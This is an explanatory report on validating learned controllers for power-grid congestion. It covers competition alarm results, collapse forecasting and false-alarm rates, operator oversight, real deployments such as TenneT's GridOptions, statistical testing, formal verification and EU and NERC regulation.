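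An agent earned 100 alarm points for every week it completed. If the grid collapsed without a valid alarm, it lost 200. A valid alarm came between 10 and 60 minutes before the collapse, and its score depended on timing and location. Marot and colleagues print a formula in which the score falls in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes, but their published results fit a squared version:

alarm score = 100 · F · [ 1 − ((35 − t)/25)² ]

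Here t is the warning time in minutes, and F is 1 if the agent picked the right area and about 0.67 if it didn't. An alarm 20 minutes before the collapse would earn 64 points with the right area and 43 with the wrong one.

Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which represented the operator's limited capacity to respond. The budget held at most three units and recovered at 1.5 units a day, so an agent needed 16 hours to regain one alarm. This discouraged constant alarms, but it also meant that an agent that used up its budget at the start of a storm could not raise another alarm for many hours, even if conditions on the grid got worse.

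| | Winner (xd_silly) | Runner-up (SupremaciaChina) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Collapses with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The two agents completed the same number of weeks, so the alarms account for much of the difference in their overall scores. The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them cleared the overload. The runner-up used rules that reacted to existing overloads and missing lines, and a learned model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate. It reacted quickly to any overload, which used up its alarm budget.

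Both agents were poor at locating the trouble. The published scores imply that eight of their nine valid alarms named the wrong area, which is worse than random guessing among the three areas.

The two agents had a total of seven collapses without a valid alarm. In six of these, the best alarm came too late, only ten minutes before the collapse and often right after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. The agents could not have known when an attack would come, but they could have checked in advance whether the grid would survive one. A storm would also cause sudden outages on important lines, so the alarms were least reliable in the kind of event where an operator would most need them.

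The seventh case shows how a handover can go wrong. In one January week, the runner-up raised an alarm 75 minutes before the collapse, too early to count, and then ran out of alarm budget. After that, it made a long series of changes that left the grid far from its original layout. An operator taking over at that point would have had no recent warning and an unfamiliar grid. The winner got through the same period with four actions.

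Most alarms did not precede a collapse. The winning agent raised roughly 83 alarms over about 132 simulated days, or 0.63 a day, but only five of its collapses had a valid alarm, which makes about one useful alarm in 17. Some of the others probably marked real difficulties that the agent later resolved, but they would still have interrupted an operator.

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when combined with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 when combined with an agent that searched for good actions. A capable controller resolves many of the overloads that trigger the alarm, so the rule wastes its limited alarms on them, and the remaining collapses have less obvious causes. A warning system that works with a weak controller may therefore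 need to be redesigned for a better one.

Adding a check for the loss of each line on the opponent's list raised the results to 21 and 13 scenarios. This supports warning about lost N-1 security before an overload appears, although the check covered only outages the opponent could cause.

The organisers concluded that neither leading agent was trustworthy enough yet. In the competition, an alarm had no effect on the simulated grid and nobody took over, so the results don't show whether a person with 35 minutes' notice could have prevented the collapses.

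### Forecasting a collapse

A separate program can monitor the grid and estimate whether the controller is about to fail. Lehna and colleagues trained several such programs on runs of their three agents on the 118-substation grid. The best was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The dataset contained 189,563 grid states. Half were heavily loaded states that the grid survived, and the other half came in equal numbers from 5, 15 and 25 minutes before a collapse. LightGBM correctly distinguished survival from failure in 87 percent of test states and in the same share of 6,036 states from the competition's validation scenarios. When it also had to predict the time left before a collapse, its accuracy on the test states was 82 percent.

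The forecasts were much less certain further ahead. For states 25 minutes before a collapse, the model still put the probability of survival at 38 percent on average. This average doesn't show how many of the collapses the model missed. Lehna and colleagues explain that such states are hard to distinguish from safe ones, since a sudden attack can bring down the grid very quickly. Even a correct forecast at 25 minutes would give the operator ten minutes less warning than the competition's ideal.

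The model also relied heavily on signs of trouble that an operator could already see. Sixteen of its 30 most important inputs measured how long particular lines had been overloaded. Another of the 30 identified which agent was controlling the grid, so a forecaster trained on one agent may need retraining when the agent changes.

### False alarms when failures are rare

The 87 percent accuracy comes from data in which half of the states preceded a collapse. On a real grid almost none do, and this greatly changes what an alarm means. If p is the share of states that precede a collapse, d the share of these that trigger an alarm, and f the share of safe states that trigger one by mistake, then

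P(collapse given an alarm) = d·p / [ d·p + f·(1 − p) ]

Suppose the forecaster correctly classifies 87 percent of states that precede a collapse and 87 percent of those that don't (d = 0.87, f = 0.13). If half of all states precede a collapse, as in the study (p = 0.5), 87 percent of alarms are genuine, but that share drops to 0.7 percent if only one state in 1,000 does.

The number of interruptions may be more informative for a control room. Suppose a grid has 20 heavily loaded five-minute states a day, or 7,300 a year, and one of those 7,300 comes before a collapse. In the table, the forecaster is assumed to have an 87 percent chance of catching that one.

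| False-alarm rate | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 949 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 73 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.7 | 54% |

At 13 percent, the operator would get two or three false alarms a day. If each took half an hour to study, they would take 475 hours a year. Most operators would probably stop studying them long before a real one arrived. Many false alarms would come in runs, because each state resembles the next, so there might be fewer separate interruptions.

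The lower rows are optimistic because they keep the detection rate at 87 percent. A designer lowers the false-alarm rate by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, which makes the forecaster miss more collapses or report them later. It is also hard to prove that the false-alarm rate is so low. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 independent safe states without a false alarm, or about four years at 7,300 states a year.

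The forecaster could trigger an automatic simulation of likely outages and alert the operator only if the simulation confirmed the danger. If this check removed 99 percent of the false alarms, they would fall from 949 a year to about nine.

Operators could also take the conditions into account when judging an alarm. If one state in ten precedes a collapse during a severe storm, 43 percent of the original forecaster's alarms would be genuine, compared with well under 1 percent on an ordinary day. This assumes the forecaster is as accurate in the storm as in its training data, but a storm unlike the controller's training data may well be unlike the forecaster's too.

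### Recommending or acting automatically

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, RTE researchers Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue for an assistant that recommends actions and leaves decisions to people. They say that operating a grid requires coordination, accountability and the ability to explain decisions, which they think only humans can reasonably provide today. They also expect people and machines to complement each other, because a neural network can quickly recognise familiar patterns, while an operator can reason about situations new to both.

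Marot and colleagues regard over-reliance and loss of skill as two of the most damaging risks for control rooms. Operators who usually accept persuasive recommendations may gradually lose their knowledge of the grid, with potentially catastrophic results when the system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the underlying argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that automation leaves people with the most difficult situations, so they need more skill than before but get less practice. Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving to counter this.

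This argument is plausible, but it rests on research in psychology and experience with other automated systems. The paper gives no measurements of operators' skill before and after they began using an assistant. A utility that introduces an assistant could collect this evidence by having operators solve simulated emergencies without it every few months and comparing the results.

Some practical evidence suggests that people can have trouble working with automated advice. The 2021 competition's organisers cite an MIT study in which people who played the card game Hanabi with AI teammates could find them frustrating. In the Dutch control room, engineers found that a new set of switching plans every day could overload operators, who had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. These problems of trust and workload can appear well before anyone loses a skill.

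Recommendations also don't help when there is no time to read them. The 2025 Iberian blackout was complete 32 seconds after the first large trip, so protection against such events has to be automatic. Requiring a person to approve every action would also delay a controller during a series of faults. Baidu's winning agent in 2020, for example, needed 20 actions in four hours to survive one attack.

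Constant human supervision isn't a dependable safeguard. Marot and colleagues warn in their 2021 competition paper that people may be physiologically unable to stay vigilant all the time. An operator who has watched a controller succeed for months may approve its next action without checking it carefully.

A sensible way to divide the work is by the time available. Relays and other fixed protection can deal with events that last seconds. If there are only a few minutes, a controller could choose from actions that operators approved in advance, with an automatic fallback if the controller fails. Operators would study what each action does before an emergency, when they have time. With half an hour or more, the controller can recommend actions and let the operator decide.

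*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates the slower kind of assistance. When the grid enters an unsafe state, the assistant searches for topology actions that would relieve the congestion and checks whether the results would be N-1 secure. The operator evaluates the suggestions and makes the final decision. The paper also notes that operators of real grids anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance, so advice that begins only when the grid is unsafe may come later than they want.

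*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader design. It comes from AI4REALNET, a European project on electricity, rail and air traffic whose partners include RTE and TenneT. The assistant anticipates problems and learns from the operator's feedback, while a separate function monitors the assistant's behaviour for anomalies. The assistant can also require operators to contribute to the reasoning, or point out patterns in their past decisions, which might help preserve their skills.

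GridOptions, a planning tool that TenneT already uses, shows operators the evidence for and against several options instead of asking them to accept or reject one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this helps prevent operators from relying on the tool too much or too little. This seems reasonable for planning, but comparing options takes time, so it is less suitable for a handover that leaves operators ten minutes to act.

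### What grid operators use in 2025 and 2026

TenneT's GridOptions is the clearest example of a related tool in real use. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. It helps operators plan switching actions in part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where solar parks have increased congestion. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report nine controllable substations, while de Jong and colleagues reported eight in 2025.

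GridOptions does not use reinforcement learning. It relies on load-flow calculations and conventional optimisation:

1. For every permitted layout and each time step of the next day, it calculates the line flows with all equipment in service and after each single outage. A fast linear approximation makes this feasible.
2. It selects layouts that stay within limits for long periods.
3. It looks for the best sequences of these layouts, weighing line loading against the amount of switching.
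4. It groups similar sequences and keeps about 20 to 30 of them.
5. It checks these with a full power-flow calculation in the software that operators already use.

The operators do this planning the evening before, when they can wait about an hour for results. They see each plan's predicted loading and required switching, and decide which to use. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. They excluded layouts with more than three open busbar couplers (the switches that join the busbars within a substation), which keeps the grid closer to a state that operators know.

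In the first deployment, TenneT simplified the process further because the daily calculation took too long and a new set of plans each day risked overloading the operators. The tool checks a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast, and engineers update the list perhaps once a month after evaluating new plans with the operators. This gives up some flexibility so that operators can understand the plans before they need them.

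The results provide little evidence of how a learned controller would behave in an emergency, because GridOptions works from forecasts for the next day, covers a small area, and leaves a person to choose every plan. De Jong and colleagues say that transmission operators still make minimal use of topology control in general, and that machine learning might speed up the calculations enough to extend the tool.

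Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) surveyed similar tools in late 2025. Its *Network Topology Optimisation* found partly developed tools in use at 13 transmission operators, but none was fully integrated with an operator's other computer systems. Support staff usually ran the simulations and advised the control room. One such tool in North America had saved $100 million in congestion costs, so this kind of software can be valuable without controlling the grid.

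Use of reinforcement learning was far less advanced. NESO found that a handful of operators were in the early stages of using machine learning, and described the processes for managing reinforcement learning and graph networks in operation as "in their infancy". NESO named no operator with a reinforcement learning pilot. However, the survey included interviews with nine operators and concentrated on topology tools, so there may be pilots elsewhere or for other tasks such as voltage control. NESO's proposed plan for Britain begins with a conventional tool for overloaded lines in 2028 and doesn't reach a complete system until 2036.

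The survey also found that operators were not apprehensive about AI if it helped with their work. Their main difficulties were practical, including underdeveloped control-room screens and network models that did not match those in their existing systems. Such a mismatch could be dangerous during a handover, because the controller might recommend switching for a grid that differs from the one the operator sees.

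American grid operators also describe AI as support for people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations that could help operators decide faster in critical moments. PJM runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that PJM is not talking about autonomous operation and that the operator's discretion is "more important than ever". Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time.

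Electric utilities already use other kinds of AI more widely. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use it to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. An operator taking over from a controller would need that information within minutes, and investigators would need it after a blackout.

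In September 2026, New York decided to monitor utilities' use of AI, which includes inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). Regulators see new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities will have to report twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*), and their reports could eventually show whether they are giving learned systems any control over the grid.

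None of these surveys and reports ties a learned controller to a real outage, and the official investigations of the blackouts in South Australia, the Balkans and Iberia and of the 2021 power cuts in Texas don't either. This is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because there is little sign that anyone uses them to run a transmission grid. The poor audit trails that Wilden describes could also make a learned system's contribution to an outage hard to detect.

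## Deciding whether a controller is fit for use

No learned controller has a public record of running a transmission grid, so an operator considering one has to rely on tests. Published tests are often too narrow for this. Xie, in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that studies still depend heavily on offline accuracy and a few simulated scenarios. Many don't assess how a model's errors would affect voltage, frequency or the restoration of supply.

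Reinforcement learning runs some real energy equipment, but these jobs are easier than controlling a power grid. Su and colleagues list gas turbines, cooling systems and coal-fired boilers. Google's data-centre controller chooses cooling settings every five minutes, and a local control system verifies them before carrying them out. A system called DeepThermal raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52 percent at coal plants in China, but the experiments lasted only 60 to 90 minutes, so they provide almost no evidence of how it would perform in rare emergencies.

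Su and colleagues advise against using even safety-focused reinforcement learning for relay protection or core grid dispatch, where conventional methods give stronger guarantees. For other tasks, they recommend starting with low-risk pilots such as microgrids, then moving to regional grids and only later to critical functions such as frequency stability.

### Eight stages of validation

It makes sense to start with tests that take little effort and quickly expose a bad controller, and to give the controller control of a real grid only in the last stage. The pass conditions below are a starting point, and an operator should set its own before testing begins, because it may be tempted to relax a condition that a promising controller has just missed.

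| Stage | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out scenarios | Run weeks that played no part in training or tuning | The controller completes at least as many weeks as a simple search and never loses a week that doing nothing would survive |
| 2. Full N-1 sweep | Remove every line, transformer and generator in turn, from many starting states | The grid returns within limits before the relays act, wherever an available action can achieve this |
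| 3. Multiple outages and weather | Run selected N-k cases, storms, heatwaves and false readings | The estimated yearly failure rate is below the agreed figure |
| 4. Second simulator | Replay the hardest cases with voltage and fast dynamics included | No action causes instability or collapse |
| 5. Hardware in the loop | Connect the real control equipment to a simulator running in real time | Commands arrive in time, and the fallback takes over if messages are late or lost |
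| 6. Silent running | Feed in live data for at least a year and record the proposed actions without sending them | No proposal would have broken a limit, and engineers can explain the disagreements with operators |
| 7. Advice only | Show recommendations to operators, who decide | Operators catch bad advice planted as a test and can still solve drills unaided |
| 8. Limited authority | Allow a short list of reversible actions in one area | The controller stays within its list, and monitoring withdraws its authority as soon as it crosses a set limit |

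The exception in stage 2 covers unwinnable cases, but the tester has to show that a case is unwinnable. If the solver can't solve the power flow, as happened in most of Shamseldein's line-outage tests, the case should count as a failure until someone explains why the solver failed.

The 118-substation grid has 186 lines and 62 generators, so testing the loss of each one separately means simulating 248 outages. Repeating this from 500 starting states takes 124,000 tests, or about 34 hours at one second each. The starting states should include layouts that the controller itself creates by switching, since many failures happen in switched layouts. The tests cover all 248 outages but only a sample of demand and weather. If a line's outage causes no failure in 500 independent states, it could still cause one in up to 0.6 percent of states.

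Repeated attempts can also allow a bad controller to pass. Suppose ten versions each have a true failure rate of 2 percent, and the test requires 100 runs without a failure. Each version has a 13 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 76 percent. The final version therefore needs to be tested on scenarios that its designers have never seen.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal delays that a simulator leaves out. Su and colleagues note that some emergency controls have to respond within 100 to 300 milliseconds. If a reading takes 80 milliseconds to arrive, the decision takes 90 and the command takes another 80, the total is 250. If the command is lost once and sent again, the total rises to at least 330, which is too late. The test should therefore include lost messages, restarts and breakers that don't move.

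A less obvious weakness of silent running is that the controller never has to deal with the results of its own actions, because its data comes from a grid run by human operators. A policy that would gradually drift into a poor layout can look sensible every day, because the operators keep the real grid in a layout they know. One way to detect this drift is to start a simulation from the live state each morning, let the controller run it for a week, and apply the outages that actually occur.

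Passing all eight stages approves one version of the controller on one grid. A new power line or further training can change how the controller behaves, as retraining did with Shamseldein's frequency controller. After either change, the controller should go back through the simulated stages before it regains any control of the grid.

### What a clean test record proves

If a controller passes n independent runs without failing, the highest failure rate p that fits this record at 95 percent confidence is

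p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 52 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The hierarchical controller in Malik's stress test survived all 20 runs, but its true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as 14 percent. Even if the controller ran silently for a year without failing in any of the 52 weeks, and the weeks were independent, it could still fail in about three weeks a year.

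To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs if none fails, 4,700 if one fails and 6,300 if two fail. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs after each failure until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

Runs of the same week are not fully independent, because they share the same demand and weather. If each week is run m times and the outcomes have a correlation of c, then N runs are worth roughly

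N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. Lehna and colleagues ran 1,662 weeks ten times each. With a correlation of 0.5, the 16,620 runs would be worth only about 3,000.

Rare events make random testing much less useful. A week that occurs once in 20 years has about a 1 in 1,040 chance of being drawn, so 1,662 randomly chosen weeks would contain it 1.6 times on average and would have a 20 percent chance of missing it. If it appeared twice and the controller survived both times, the controller could still fail in up to 78 percent of such weeks.

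### Testing on the event itself

The remedy is to simulate the rare event directly and multiply the failure rate by how often the event occurs:

yearly failures = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

Here f is the number of times a year that each kind of event occurs, and p is the probability that the controller fails during such an event. Suppose the controller survives 300 independent versions of a once-in-20-years storm. Then p is below about 1 percent, and such storms should cause fewer than 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 failures a year, or one every 2,000 years. Testing on randomly chosen weeks would require about 312,000 weeks without a failure to support the same claim.

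The storm frequency is often the least certain part of this calculation. If a 60-year record contains three such storms, the best estimate is one in 20 years, but the 95 percent range runs from about one in 100 years to one in 7. At one storm in 7 years, the bound on failures rises to about one in 700 years. Climate change adds further error because the past frequency may no longer hold.

The storm model can also be wrong. Running 300 versions reduces random error, but not the error from something every version leaves out, such as the protection setting that South Australia's wind farms shared in 2016. The total also excludes any event that nobody thought to list, so it is best treated as the risk from known events.

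Importance sampling mixes rare and ordinary events in one test. The test program generates storms far more often than they occur, then gives each failed run a weight to correct for this:

w = natural probability / probability in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. Suppose half of 1,000 test weeks contain the once-in-20-years storm. A failure in a storm week then has a weight of (1/1,040)/0.5, or 1/520, and a failure in an ordinary week has a weight of about 2. If the controller fails in 50 storm weeks and no ordinary weeks, the estimate is (50/520)/1,000, or about one failure in 200 years, with a random error of around 14 percent. If the 1,000 weeks were instead sampled at their natural frequency, the same controller would have a 91 percent chance of showing no failures.

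Large weights can make the estimate unstable. If only ten of the 1,000 test weeks were ordinary, one failure among them would have a weight of about 100 and raise the estimated failure rate to 10 percent a week. If none of the ten failed, the true rate in ordinary weeks could still be as high as 26 percent. The test therefore needs many ordinary weeks. It also has to give every kind of failure some chance of appearing, because weighting can't correct for cases the program never generates.

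Importance sampling still requires knowing how often storms occur. If storms are twice as frequent as assumed, their true contribution to the risk is twice the estimate.

### What formal verification can prove

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, while formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a chosen range. Take a very small network that computes

h = max(0, 10ρ − 9)

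and acts whenever h is above 0.5. For every ρ between 1.0 and 1.2, h lies between 1 and 3, so the network always acts in response to an overload in this range. If the range starts at 0.9 instead, the claim is false. At ρ = 0.92, for example, h is 0.2 and the network does nothing. A verifier either proves the claim or finds a counterexample like this one, unless it runs out of time.

Many neural networks consist of units with the form y = max(0, x). If x always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l below zero and u above it, a verifier can replace the unit with

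y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ x − l(1 − b)

where b is either 0 or 1. An optimiser then searches for the input that comes closest to breaking the claim. A network with 150 units has up to 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of these switches. Good solvers rule out most of them without checking each one, but the time needed can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used this approach on networks that classify grid states as secure or insecure. They demonstrated it on test systems with 9, 14 and 162 buses, for N-1 security and for stability after small disturbances. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), they and two colleagues bounded the worst errors of networks that predict generator settings, on grids of up to 300 buses. The guaranteed worst-case errors were up to ten times as large as the worst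 found by sampling. These errors occurred at the edges of the training range, and training on a wider range reduced them.

Those results are a good reason to use verification alongside testing, but they cover single predictions. Proving that a controller will keep a grid running for a week is much harder, because the controller makes 2,016 decisions and each action changes the next input through nonlinear power flows. Many controllers also run a simulation before choosing an action, so a proof about the neural network alone would cover only part of the system.

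A proof applies only within its stated range, so one that covers demand increases of up to 10 percent does not apply when a heatwave raises demand by 15 percent. For a congestion controller, verification is probably most useful for narrow claims, such as that the neural network never recommends disconnecting a certain line while the neighbouring line is out of service.

### Gaps between the simulator and a real grid

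A controller can pass thousands of simulated runs because the simulator omits the conditions that would make the controller fail. The usual congestion simulators have several gaps that matter more in extreme events.

| Gap | What can happen on a real grid | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage collapse | Reactive power runs short and voltage falls, even on lines below their thermal limits | Model generators' reactive limits and automatic transformers |
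| Fast dynamics | Generators swing against each other or frequency drops between two decisions | Simulate the seconds after each disturbance in steps of milliseconds |
| Protection misoperation | A relay trips a healthy line or fails to clear a fault | Add a wrong or missing trip to each outage |
| Substation limits | The equipment can't form the layout that the controller requests | Check every action against the substation's wiring plan |
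| Maintenance | A line can't return to service while a crew is working on it | Separate on-site work from work that allows remote control |

Marchesini and colleagues point out the last two gaps. Operators can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar, and each substation can connect only a limited number of components. Part of a controller's score may therefore come from layouts that are impossible in practice. They also want better models of storage and of phase-shifting transformers, which steer power between lines.

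A detailed simulator is too slow to replace the simple one. To simulate a week, the simple one takes 2,016 five-minute steps, while the detailed one takes about 60 million 10-millisecond steps. The detailed simulator is more practical for replaying only the minute after each outage or switching action, which takes 6,000 steps per event. A minute is long enough to show generators falling out of sync with each other, though slower voltage collapses need several minutes.

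Relay failures need their own test cases because a hidden defect may appear only when a nearby fault stresses the relay. These cases can pair each line outage on the 118-substation grid with a wrong trip of another line at the same substation. That takes several hundred cases, far fewer than testing every pair of lines, and the two outages in each case are more likely to happen together than those in most other pairs.

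Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that they are accurate if both use the same wrong data, such as the overstated line ratings before the 2024 Balkan blackout. A better check is to simulate a past disturbance and compare the simulated voltages and flows with the recorded ones. If the simulator can't reproduce that disturbance, there is little reason to trust its prediction for a worse one.

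### The EU rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

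Under the new definition, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or user assistance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A congestion controller is hard to classify as high-risk or not because it may both reduce costs and prevent blackouts. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples, but none is a controller that switches lines itself. Demand forecasting is outside the high-risk category. A system that only warns the control centre of a likely outage is also outside it, because operators decide what to do and other safeguards exist. The page puts anomaly detection inside the category when it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but elsewhere puts similar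 detection outside because a person checks the results.

A controller with authority to switch transmission lines would probably be high-risk, since a mistake could cut power to hospitals and homes. A tool that only recommends actions is harder to classify. Tjhay and colleagues treat congestion management as high-risk even when a human dispatcher makes the decision, but the Commission's examples suggest that some advisory tools would not be. A developer who expects to give an advisory tool limited authority later would be wise to prepare for the high-risk category from the start.

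Whether a controller counts as high-risk also depends on the operator's legal status. Under the draft guidelines, the category covers only organisations that a government has designated as critical entities, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission operator but not at a small local network.

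The examples may still change. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, before the EU adopted the amended Act. In its commentary *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

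- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes electricity supply.
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A controller that enters service in early 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years. Learned controllers may need retraining whenever the grid changes, so their exemption could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

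Once the rules apply, Article 15 will require high-risk systems to achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Tjhay and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't provide a method for measuring robustness. It also lets providers of critical infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, so poorly chosen tests might go unnoticed until after an accident.

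The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess neural networks. Two of its properties suit grid controllers well. Stability means the output holds steady when the input changes slightly, and reachability concerns whether the system can end up in a given state, such as a blackout. The standard mainly addresses classification and regression and doesn't supply performance metrics, so Tjhay and colleagues based some of their robustness metrics on these two properties.

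Using this standard doesn't give a developer a legal presumption of compliance, which comes only from the EU's harmonised standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI so far, on quality management. The standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025.

### The North American rules

NERC writes the mandatory reliability standards for North American power grids, and the federal regulator FERC approves them for the United States. As of 2025, none of these standards dealt specifically with learned controllers. The organisations that run the grid have the same duties under the standards whatever software they use.

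TOP-001 requires transmission operators to ensure that someone assesses the grid's state and the effects of likely outages at least every 30 minutes. PER-003 requires certified people in the main control-room roles. A controller's good benchmark score doesn't satisfy either requirement.

A controller that switches lines automatically might also count as a remedial action scheme, NERC's term for automation that detects predetermined grid conditions and takes corrective action. Under PRC-012, the regional reliability coordinator must review such a scheme before it enters service. Planners then evaluate it at least every five years and consider what would happen if it operated by mistake. It is unclear how "predetermined" would apply to a neural network that responds to thousands of measurements, so a developer should settle this with the coordinator early.

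In 2025, FERC approved another standard, TPL-008, which requires planners to study extreme heat and cold at least every five years. The standard covers the whole grid, but its cases would be useful in stage 3 because they use local weather records.

State regulators can add their own requirements, as New York did in 2026 when it ordered utilities to report their use of AI. Su and colleagues say that regulators generally want strong theoretical guarantees, thorough validation and decisions that people can interpret, which are hard to provide with current safe reinforcement learning methods.

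### Checklist for a reviewer

| Question | Send the controller back if |
|---|---|
| What can it do, and how quickly must it act? | The task needs a faster response than the tests achieved |
| How do doing nothing and a simple search perform on the same cases? | The developer gives only the controller's own score |
| Did the final test use new scenarios? | The team tuned the controller after seeing them |
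| How many independent runs were there, and how many failed? | The results contain only an average survival rate |
| Which single outages did the sweep include? | It covered only the opponent's list or only the original layout |
| How did the tester model storms and heatwaves? | Random single-line outages stand in for bad weather |
| How often does each rare event occur? | The estimate has no source or uncertainty range |
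| What happened to cases the solver couldn't solve? | The tester left them out of the results |
| Did a second simulator cover voltage, dynamics and relay errors? | All the evidence comes from five-minute steps |
| How often does the shield or fallback take over? | Nobody measured it, or the learned part does little of the work |
| What happens if data or commands are late, missing or false? | The tests assumed perfect communications |
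| Can operators take over in time? | They have not practised with the layouts the controller creates |
| Who can withdraw its authority, and what does so automatically? | The answer depends on someone noticing a problem |
| Can investigators reconstruct each decision? | The logs omit the inputs, the software version or the rejected actions |
| Which version passed the tests? | The developer has retrained it or the grid has changed since |
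| Which legal duties apply? | The developer assumes that an advisory label settles the matter |
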